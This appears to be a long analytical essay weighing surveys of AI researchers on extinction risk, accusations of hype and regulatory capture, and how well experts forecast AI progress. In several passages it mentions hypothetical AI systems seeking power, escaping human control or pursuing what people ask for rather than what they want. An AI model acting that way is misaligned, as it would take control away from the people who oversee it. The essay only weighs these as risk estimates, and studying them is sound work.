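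An open question is better than a probability question for finding out what researchers consider most pressing, because it doesn't suggest an answer. The London results are good evidence against the claim that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. They are also consistent with the suspicion that many of AI Impacts' respondents had not been thinking about the subject until the survey raised it. However, a survey still has to ask for probability estimates directly to get them.

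The best way to connect the two kinds of result would be to ask the same people both questions, starting with the open one. Respondents would name their main worry before anyone mentioned extinction. Researchers could then count how many of those who named something else still estimated a substantial risk of extinction.

### What the two teams say about each other

O'Donovan and colleagues think the wording of AI Impacts' 2023 survey undermines its value. They object that the survey treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides the diversity and uncertainty of the researchers' opinions. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

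The charge about privileged knowledge is overstated, since Grace and colleagues write that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and that nobody should treat the predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. The point about diversity is partly right. AI Impacts' data show enormous disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is, and its write-ups highlight this. But the survey shows less about researchers' other worries, because AI Impacts chose the eleven scenarios that respondents rated. A researcher whose main concern was hype or a lack of public understanding could have expressed it more easily in the London survey.

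AI Impacts criticised the London survey in turn in its October 2025 post on methodology. It said that the London sample was 53 percent larger but that the survey's methods appeared worse in most relevant ways. Besides the lower response rate, it complained that the team was not transparent about how it chose whom to survey, did not appear to have tried to measure non-response bias, and had apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

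The March 2026 paper answers some of this criticism. It gives the subject categories and dates the team used to find papers, and says that the analysis covers only people who completed the survey and ticked "yes" on a consent form. The 1,058 completed questionnaires that the team left out therefore presumably lacked consent. The complaint about non-response still stands, because O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond but do not estimate the effect. AI Impacts at least compared the public records of respondents and non-respondents.

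These faults affect some uses of the results more than others. If people who fear extinction had been only half as likely as others to answer the London survey, the true share naming it would be about 6.6 percent instead of 3.4. Extinction would still be a minority concern, so the finding about priorities holds even with a fair amount of bias. But even a perfect sample would not support the argument that researchers see little danger of extinction, because the London team never asked them how likely they thought it was.

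Both teams' results are also old for such a fast-changing field, and neither set can show what researchers think at the end of 2026.

### Doubts about scaling

O'Donovan and colleagues speak more favourably of a survey that an AAAI panel published in 2025, which asked researchers to reflect on their own field. Of the 475 respondents, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Scaling means building larger models with more data and computing power.

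Sceptics can reasonably use this against the claim that general intelligence will follow automatically from bigger models. It doesn't bear directly on how dangerous AI is, because a researcher who doubts that scaling is enough may expect new methods to succeed. Someone who gives current approaches a 10 percent chance of producing general intelligence within 30 years, and new ideas a further 60 percent, would be among the 76 percent and still think general intelligence more likely than not. A need for new methods might delay general intelligence and leave more time to prepare, but it is little evidence of what would happen afterwards.

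In the London survey, 51 percent of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 24 percent disagreed and the rest chose neither. The surveys' samples and wording differ, so this can't show how many individuals hold both opinions, but a person can doubt that one approach will lead to general intelligence and still expect it to arrive. About 5 percent of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main concern, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. Hype was the main concern for 2 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second.

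The AAAI panel also reported that 77 percent of respondents prioritized "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over pursuing general intelligence directly. If AI Impacts' questions are loaded, so is this one, since few people would reject an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. Even so, the answer does not suggest that respondents were indifferent to risk.

### The November 2026 report on slowing AI down

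The new survey that Sandle reported on found a majority for slowing or stopping frontier AI (the most capable models), which looks like evidence against the idea that researchers are unconcerned. It is also more recent than anything published by AI Impacts or the London team. But no account of its methods had turned up by early December, so it is unclear whom the pollsters invited, how many replied or exactly what they asked.

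The question's wording could greatly affect the result. A researcher who supports a slowdown only if every country joins in might answer differently depending on whether the question includes that condition. "Slowing or stopping" also combines two policies, and the majority might disappear if they were counted separately. Someone might want a slowdown because of job losses or the power of large companies, without believing that AI could cause extinction, so a majority for slowing down would not show how likely researchers think a catastrophe is.

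Defenders of AI Impacts should therefore not cite the November survey as confirmation of the 5 percent figure. If they object when critics use Etzioni's question about dates to measure danger, they can't use a question about policy to measure it either. Anyone can at least look up the questions and the number of respondents for the AI Impacts surveys.

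## Hype, funding and regulatory capture as motives

Critics who consider the extinction questions loaded often suspect that someone benefits from the wording. Tim van Erven, who regretted answering the 2023 survey, told Scientific American that "vague, hyped-up notions" of AI serve as a smokescreen for more urgent problems. He did not say who was behind the smokescreen, but other critics have accused the survey's funders, researchers who talk about extinction, and AI companies.

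Critics first accused chief executives, and scientists who had signed public warnings, of hyping AI or seeking favourable laws. Only the complaint about funding was first aimed at AI Impacts. In May 2023 many of these executives and scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a sceptical reply from the same week, describes them as "a powerful group of AI technologists".

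People who sign a public statement on AI risk attach their names and job titles to it in order to be heard, whereas the 2,778 people who answered AI Impacts' October 2023 survey did so in confidence. An accusation of self-interest that fits a chief executive may not fit them, so anyone who extends it to the survey needs separate evidence.

### Funding from effective altruists

Grace and colleagues name two funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and time and considers AI one of the main threats to humanity. Scientific American reported that these ties had made some researchers suspect the movement of influencing the extinction questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies effective altruism's campaigns on AI, told the magazine that more and more people were reconsidering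 whether to let the movement "set the agenda for the AI industry".

The ties go beyond money, since Grace and colleagues thank Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, and Jaan Tallinn, a major donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others, for help with the research. Tallinn also led the first large investment in Anthropic, in 2021. Critics have good reason to ask whether these ties affected the results.

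In AI Impacts' account of its methods, Grace replies that such work has been easy to fund, so her team has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money goes to respondents, and argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce bias to satisfy the donor. She also told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

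Her point about payments is the stronger one, because a pollster who wanted only worried respondents would not pay uninterested ones to take part. Easy funding proves less. Donors who think extinction is important may support a researcher who already agrees with them, and who can honestly run a survey that includes extinction without having to please them.

If the funders wanted alarming results and AI Impacts obliged, there should be signs of it. The team might have adjusted the questions or the analysis until the numbers looked bad, or left out results that suited the sceptics. But nearly all the questions date from 2016. The team also registered its plan for the 2023 analysis in advance and put the anonymised data online, which makes it harder to pick a convenient calculation afterwards. (It does nothing to prevent slanted questions.)

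AI Impacts also published findings that would not help a campaign to raise alarm about AI. It asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55 percent answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Other respondents, asked about eleven traits that AI systems might have by 2043, considered "take actions to attain power" the least likely, although that trait is central to a prominent argument for extinction risk. Some respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Most of them called it an important problem, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

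Other surveys provide a rough check on AI Impacts' results. Allan Dafoe, who worked on AI Impacts' first survey, also worked on the 2019 survey, in which the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was only 2 percent, so researchers from the same circle do not always get the same figure. In 2023 the polling firm Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end", and 72 percent were optimistic and 17 percent pessimistic. The optimistic share is close to the 68 percent of AI Impacts' respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad.

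The critics have a better case about topics and emphasis. AI Impacts presented Russell's argument without a reply. It also reports that 70 percent of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, a result its funders would welcome. But its examples of such research included making AI systems easier to interpret and studying how to spread AI's benefits, and a respondent could want more of both without fearing extinction. The abstract of the 2025 paper gives the share of respondents who put the risk at 10 percent or more but omits the less dramatic median of 5 percent.

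The interests of the funders and researchers therefore probably explain why the survey covers catastrophe so heavily. No published evidence suggests that these interests changed respondents' answers.

### Researchers who talk up the danger

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, says in his newsletter column *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2024) that some entrepreneurs use the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors, on the reasoning that anything powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot of money. He also says he has watched people begin with mild warnings, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist. He thinks that once they have taken a public position, the wish to seem consistent keeps them from changing it.

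Exaggerating risk to gain attention, funding or favorable regulation requires an audience, but nobody outside the research team learns what a particular respondent to AI Impacts' survey entered. The $50 payment was also the same whatever the answer. A researcher might still exaggerate to make the whole field look important, but one answer among hundreds or thousands has almost no effect on the median. Ng's account could apply to respondents who had already warned of extinction in public and wanted to stay consistent. These can only have been a small part of the sample, since only one in ten respondents had a particular interest in the subject.

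Hype should also produce grand claims about both benefits and dangers, because a technology that might cure every disease sounds as impressive as one that might kill everyone. But the median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2022 and 2023, while the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent. The mean probabilities of both extremes fell slightly between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT made AI famous and investment surged.

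Company researchers have the most to gain if AI looks powerful, since many of them own shares. If this incentive affected their answers, they should have given higher estimates of the probability of disaster than academics did. The table shows the medians for 2023.

| Outcome | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
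| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment (direct questions) | 5% | 5% |

Company researchers were slightly more hopeful and no more worried. Rounded answers could hide a small difference between the two groups, but a strong tendency among company researchers to exaggerate danger should have shown up.

The University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues found that few researchers name extinction as their main worry. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to name hype as their greatest worry (7 percent against 4 percent). They were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which we would not expect if they were frightening people to promote their employers' products.

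### Reasons to play the danger down

Those answers better fit the opposite suspicion, that people who earn their living from AI prefer to think it is safe. Confidentiality removes the fear of embarrassing an employer, but it doesn't remove the discomfort of believing that one's own work is dangerous. Academics who build AI may feel that discomfort too.

Company leaders also have a reason to be reassuring, because frightened voters may demand strict laws. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has dismissed such fears for years. If extinction talk were simply good for business, both men would have had reason to encourage it instead of playing it down.

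The survey can't separate the incentive to exaggerate risk from the incentive to downplay it. Industry and academia may have the same median because both incentives are weak, or because both are strong and cancel out. A critic who mentions only the incentive to exaggerate is assuming that it outweighs the other.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. In AI, accusations of it usually involve open-source models, which anyone can download, modify and run. A company that sells access to a closed model would benefit from a law that made open models difficult to release.

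Ng made the accusation in an October 2023 interview with the Australian Financial Review. He said some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* quotes him calling that fear "a weapon for lobbyists". Later that year, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he said that licences and burdensome reporting rules would "pull up the ladder" behind established companies. He extended the charge to non-profit organisations, which he said raise money to fight "phantoms they conjured", and to individuals who earn speaking fees, but he said that some of the people who promote such fears are sincere.

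In a post that DailyAI dates to 29 October 2023, Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", as Futurism quotes him. He accused the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio of "giving ammunition" to the lobbyists, which a person can do without wanting to profit.

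LeCun also wrote that very few of his academic colleagues believed the doomsday scenarios and that the worried scientists were "singular-but-vocal exceptions", according to the longer copy of his post in *Regulate Us!*, an online forum thread. AI Impacts had closed its survey five days before the post. If believing in a scenario means expecting it, he was probably right, since the median academic put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5 percent. But 47 percent of those who answered the general version put it at 10 percent or more, which is far too many to call exceptions.

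The commercial interest was real. Altman proposed licences for the most capable models when he testified to the Senate in May 2023. Fortune (2023) reports that he also told the senators he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, though "we still need them to comply with things". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for keeping the company's models closed.

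#### What the companies lobbied for

If companies warn of extinction to get laws that hurt their competitors, we would expect them to support such laws when legislators propose them. The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) observed that technology companies were lobbying hard for favourable rules but did not all want the same ones. California later provided two tests of whether companies would support such laws.

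The first was SB 1047, a bill that passed the state legislature in August 2024. It would have required developers to write and follow safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Altman and Hassabis had signed the extinction statement the year before, yet OpenAI argued that such regulation belonged to the federal government. Anthropic first asked for changes that weakened the bill, then wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

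Two of the three executives LeCun had accused therefore led organisations that, like LeCun, opposed the bill. The bill's cost threshold would have exempted nearly all start-ups, which is hard to reconcile with Ng's picture of companies using regulation to keep out smaller competitors. His worry about open-source models fits the bill better, since opponents feared that a company such as Meta could be liable for what other people did with a model it had given away.

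The second test was SB 53, a milder law that Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the developers of the most advanced models to be more open about safety and places the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed it. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that followed comparable federal or European rules as complying with California's.

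Anthropic had a commercial reason to like SB 53, because it already published the kind of safety plans the law demands and had little to lose if its rivals had to do the same. OpenAI's preference for federal rules could also be self-serving, if it expected them to be weaker. Companies do try to shape regulation to suit themselves, but OpenAI's and Google's actions in California do not fit the simple charge that companies warning of extinction want strict laws because such laws protect them.

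The critics also have interests. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* pointed out that LeCun's employer relied on open models, and Ng invests in AI start-ups. LeCun has since left Meta to start his own company and still holds that the fears are overblown. Belshaw (2026), in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, reproduces a speech LeCun gave at a United Nations event making that argument. Anyone who dismissed his view in 2023 as Meta's business strategy would have been wrong about his reasons.

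### When a motive matters

A motive matters because it changes how much a statement reveals. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that an executive does or does not privately believe AI is dangerous, and the executive then gives a public warning. Let a be the probability that an executive who believed in the danger would give the warning, and b the probability that one who didn't would give it anyway. Then

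odds of belief after the warning = odds before × a / b.

Consider a listener who starts at even odds that an executive warning about AI risk is sincere. If a sincere executive has an 80 percent chance of giving the warning and an insincere one has a 10 percent chance, the odds rise to 8 to 1, and the listener should be 89 percent sure that the executive is sincere. If warnings attract investors, the insincere executive's chance might be 60 percent, which makes the odds only 4 to 3, or 57 percent. If that chance is also 80 percent, the warning should not change the listener's estimate.

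A strong motive to make a claim can be a reason to disregard someone's testimony, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Someone who decides that Altman would warn of extinction whatever he believed can ignore his warning, but has no new reason to think AI is safe.

A speaker's financial interest matters more when there is little other evidence. When a company announces that an unreleased model is too dangerous to sell, outsiders have little except the company's word, so its financial interest is a very good reason for doubt. But listeners can examine an argument directly. Ng accepts this in *The Psychology of AI Doom*. After listing the incentives, he writes that the motives behind any specific person's actions "are hard to guess" and that arguments about substance carry the most weight. In his Senate statement, he roughly calculates the chance of an AI takeover causing extinction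 within a century at 1 in 10 million, and readers can dispute each step without knowing his financial interests.

Survey respondents give answers without supporting arguments, so their motives are relevant to whether their answers can be trusted. Other people's motives are not. Altman's interest in licensing, for example, is not evidence about whether an anonymous doctoral student answered honestly. The pollsters' motives could influence the choice of questions and the analysis, but critics can check both directly.

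### The September 2026 warnings

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the posts that followed. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligent system aligned with human interests.

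Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views. Many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a terrible blunder or calculated "fear marketing", since Anthropic was weeks from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion.

It would have been a strange choice as marketing. An investor might be impressed by a product powerful enough to end the world, but less so if the seller doesn't know how to control it. The warnings also contributed to a political reaction that could seriously harm the company. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for other senators the following week. A determined sceptic can still call all of this publicity, but if reassuring statements would count as marketing too, the theory doesn't predict what a company will say.

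The individuals' interests varied. Coxon had given up his job. Alex Turner, who supported him, had left Google DeepMind in June. In the week he joined OpenAI's board, Paul Christiano told the public that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 percent better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once the share offering had made them rich. The question is fair, because Thomas risked nothing by making a promise that nobody can enforce. Resigning is better evidence of sincerity, since people rarely leave a well-paid job over a danger they don't believe in.

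Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and sound more frightened in private. If so, public statements understate the worry inside the companies, and confidential surveys should find more of it. The 2023 survey gives this little support, since the median company researcher put the risk at only 5 percent. That survey is three years old, though, and company researchers were less likely than academics to take part. Hubinger's public estimate was also well above the typical response. He put the chance of extinction alone within ten years at more than 10 percent, while only 41 percent of the 2023 respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance within a hundred years.

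Two months before Coxon resigned, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier (2026). They warned of a "real risk" that AI progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the most advanced work. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the concern extended beyond Anthropic and beyond junior staff.

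The statement is weaker evidence than a survey in some ways. It doesn't mention extinction or give a probability, and nobody has published a count of the employees who saw it and declined to sign. Signing was also public, and an employee whose chief executive had signed might have expected approval for doing the same. The request is mixed evidence on regulatory capture. A slowdown at the frontier would restrain the signatories' own employers first and give smaller competitors time to catch up. But rivals who agree to slow down together save money, much as members of a cartel do.

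### Philip Ball's argument

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay in Prospect in October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball argues that technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand. In this myth, AI is dangerous because its makers are geniuses, and its progress is as unstoppable as a law of nature. Ball thinks the companies have been so successful that they now seem to believe the myth themselves, so his version of the hype charge does not require anyone to be lying.

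If Ball is right, sincerity doesn't make a warning credible. Thomas may be truly frightened and Coxon may have given up a fortune, but both spent years in a culture that teaches its members to see their work as the most important event in history. Confidential answers aren't more credible either, because a person who believes that story will repeat it in private. Agreement among many employees doesn't add credibility if they all learned the story in the same place.

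Ball mainly criticizes everyone else for deferring to AI developers. He complains that journalists barely questioned where the September claims came from and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objected to how journalists decided who counted as an expert. Someone who knows how to train a language model may not know how governments, armies and markets would respond to a dangerous one, and any estimate of extinction risk depends on both. This criticism applies to AI Impacts' surveys at least as much as to Hubinger, since they ask AI researchers because those researchers build AI.

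The argument is less convincing as an account of where the fear came from, because the companies may have spread the idea but did not invent it. Ball himself traces the warnings back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book and to Stephen Hawking, and neither man worked for an AI company. AI Impacts' respondents already had a median of 5 percent in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed.

Even a complete account of why people came to hold the belief would not show whether it is true. If a locksmith advertises that a certain lock is easy to pick, customers have good reason to distrust the locksmith, but they should still check the lock.

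## Whether AI researchers can forecast

Even if the other objections all fail, and the median AI researcher sincerely sees a 5 percent chance of extinction or something comparably bad, that number is a poor guide to the risk if researchers have no way of knowing it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, writing that surveying researchers and presenting the combined numbers is "misinformative and should be ignored by policymakers".

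They are concerned about governments using forecasts of extinction, but don't mind companies using them or people making them as an academic exercise. A state that restricts what people may do, for instance by limiting the release of open AI models, owes those people reasons they can examine, and a probability alone is not such a reason.

Forecasters can base an estimate on similar past cases, which they call a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps anyone judge whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

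A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid ending a civilisation, but scientists can estimate how often large ones hit from thousands of observed small impacts, and can calculate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. There is no equivalent theory for AI catastrophe, because the unknowns are technological and political rather than physical.

The remaining basis for a forecast is personal judgement, which may deserve trust if the forecaster has a good record, even if they can't explain the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no record is relevant here. A talent for predicting elections, for example, would not lend credibility to an announcement that aliens would land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scoring barely detects people who exaggerate rare risks, and that nobody would be left to score the forecasts after an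 extinction.

### Worse than other forecasters, or no better than anyone

The claim that AI researchers can't forecast catastrophic risk could mean that trained forecasters do it better or that nobody can do it. In the first case, a reader should replace the researchers' 5 percent with the trained forecasters' number. In the second, the reader should discard both numbers and every other confident estimate, including those close to zero.

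Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that nobody can forecast catastrophic risk from AI. They add that anyone who insists on using estimates should prefer those of forecasters to those of AI researchers, because specialists tend to forecast less accurately. But they warn that even the forecasters' estimates could be vast overestimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less careful about low estimates. They also write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. As a reader pointed out in the comments under their essay, this is itself a forecast about an event they consider unforecastable. In a footnote, they explain that they concentrate on overestimates because people who want to restrict others' freedom rely on high numbers, and so carry the burden of proof. That is a defensible principle about who must justify a policy, but it doesn't make the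 risk any smaller. Nobody can check Andrew Ng's estimate of 1 in 10 million against past cases either.

The blogger titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* gives examples of errors in both directions. In one, a hypothetical friend who knows nothing about volcanoes guesses that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a 5 percent chance of erupting within 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 0.007 percent. The friend took his own ignorance as a reason to think an eruption fairly likely, and some survey respondents may have done the same.

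The other example is a real one from 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed that Trump had to survive a series of stages and had a 50 percent chance at each. This treats the stages as independent, but a candidate strong enough to survive the early ones is more likely to survive the rest. Many arguments that the risk from AI is tiny also multiply the probabilities of a chain of steps, so they can go wrong in the same way.

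### Experts and trained forecasters

The evidence that experts forecast badly comes mostly from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Over about 20 years he collected predictions from 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in 2005. On average these experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules, such as assuming a trend will continue. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-informed outsiders. Grace and colleagues cite this work among the limitations of their survey.

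Tetlock's later research was more encouraging. An American intelligence research agency sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites it as proof that keeping score can identify people who forecast substantially better than others. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports an error score of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of the best participants, who became known as superforecasters, against 0.195 for those of ordinary participants. It also warns that real problems are seldom as clear-cut as tournament questions.

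Tetlock then helped to organise the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on extinction risks, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Grace and colleagues give these figures for the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10 to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49 to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00 to 4.03% |
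| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9 to 14% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The interval around the experts' median is very wide because the group was small, and its lower end overlaps with the superforecasters' interval. Individual answers differed even more. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more and a quarter gave 0.25 percent or less, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave practically zero.

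Critics of the AI Impacts surveys can reasonably point to the 0.38 percent forecast, which comes from forecasters with proven records who spent months on the subject. But the tournament can also help test whether those records carry over to AI.

### The tournament's first results

The answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with what participants predicted in 2022. Four of the 38 questions were about AI. Three were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability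 each group gave to each actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. This goes against the claim that trained forecasters understand AI's future better than the people who work on it, at least over three years.

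It doesn't show that experts are better forecasters in general. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the gap between the best and worst groups of participants was small enough to be due to chance. On climate technology, the experts made larger mistakes. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the real cost was $7.50. The experts' forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide removed from the air was also almost twice the superforecasters', and both were far too high.

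These results suggest that the experts expected more technological change of every kind, which helped their forecasts where technology moved quickly and hurt them where it moved slowly. There were also only four AI questions, and a single cause, the rapid improvement of language models, affected them all.

Simple rules did well here, as they had in Tetlock's earlier work. Individual participants failed to beat a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which supports using surveys. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that combining forecasts helps when all the forecasters have the same bias, and the results on the AI questions support their doubt. If everybody expects too little progress, the median forecast will also be too low.

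#### Who learned from being wrong

In an earlier contest that began in 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected predictions about AI test scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that AI experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated progress at first, and that actual scores fell in the "far right tail" of what they had thought possible. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

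The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025), that surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. In late summer 2025, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar reward (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

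No accuracy scores for the panel had turned up by early December 2026, so it can't yet confirm or overturn the tournament's result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* shows that superforecasters disagree widely with one another. Median forecasts for a hard programming test were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60 percent on it by 2030. The panel has also begun asking people to revise old answers, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first such update, to a question from the opening round in the summer of 2025. Repeated questions of this kind should eventually show whether the difference Steinhardt found persists.

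### The surveys' own forecasts against events

The tournament's experts were a different group from AI Impacts' respondents, who made their own predictions. In 2023, the respondents estimated when 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. Each date below is when a task reaches a 50 percent chance of being feasible in the combined forecast reported by Grace and colleagues.

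| Task | 50% chance by | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that handles payments, from a set of specifications | 2028 | Almost certainly feasible |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 | No sign of it |
| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2045 | AI proves such theorems, but often with people guiding it |
| Solve a long-standing unsolved mathematical problem | 2050 | Done, depending on how strictly one reads the wording |

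The payments website looks easy by current standards. In October 2026 the news site 404 Media reported on mostly working AI-written copies of Adobe and Microsoft Office products, which are much larger programs. The date the respondents forecast was close, though probably a little late.

The mathematical forecasts were much further off. AI Impacts gave the Millennium Prize problems as an example of a long-standing problem, and respondents gave AI an even chance of solving such a problem within 27 years. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, was proved with AI in November 2026, about 24 years before that period ended. A month earlier, OpenAI had released an AI proof of half of another, on the mathematics of the strong nuclear force. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in November, in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, that a committee of five outside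 experts had accepted the proof.

Grace and colleagues had specified that the AI must solve the problem "without more input from humans", so under a strict reading it matters how much people contributed to each proof. The computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song wrote in their November 2026 paper on minimum spanning trees that an AI model had produced the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The problem, which concerns how to connect every point in a network using the least total length, had been open for decades. Even if no case yet meets the wording exactly, the forecast of 2050 now looks far too late.

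The task about publishable theorems sounds easier but has stricter conditions, because the AI must work routinely and alone and must also choose what to prove. Google DeepMind's agents proved one case of a well-known conjecture in number theory in December 2026, but the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided them. Respondents had expected AI to do either kind of mathematics about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel, but the mathematics did not take those extra 20 years.

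One early arrival can't refute a forecast that gives an even chance by 2050, since that leaves some chance of arrival in 2026. But the early arrival fits the results of the tournament and Steinhardt's contest, where forecasters also underestimated progress. Forecasters haven't always erred in that direction. When AI Impacts asked again about 18 tasks from its 2016 survey, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15 of them. So either the first group was too optimistic about those tasks or the later groups were too cautious.

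The surveys' record on timing is therefore poor, and the large gap between the dates for automating all tasks and all occupations was already a sign of this. Critics are right that nobody should plan around these dates. But most of the clear errors about recent progress were underestimates, which counts against the claim that AI researchers habitually exaggerate what their technology will do.

### Why errors about speed are not errors about danger

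AI researchers who badly misjudge how fast AI will progress may still be right about its dangers, just as engineers who misjudge when a bridge will be finished may still be right about whether it will stand. Most of AI Impacts' questions about extinction don't depend on a date.

Suppose a researcher in 2023 was 90 percent sure that someone would eventually build machines better than people at every task, and gave extinction a 5 percent chance, believing that only such machines could cause it. Learning that they were certain to arrive, and soon, would raise the estimate only to about 5.6 percent (5 divided by 0.9). It depends mostly on what would happen after the machines arrive, and solved mathematics problems provide little evidence about that.

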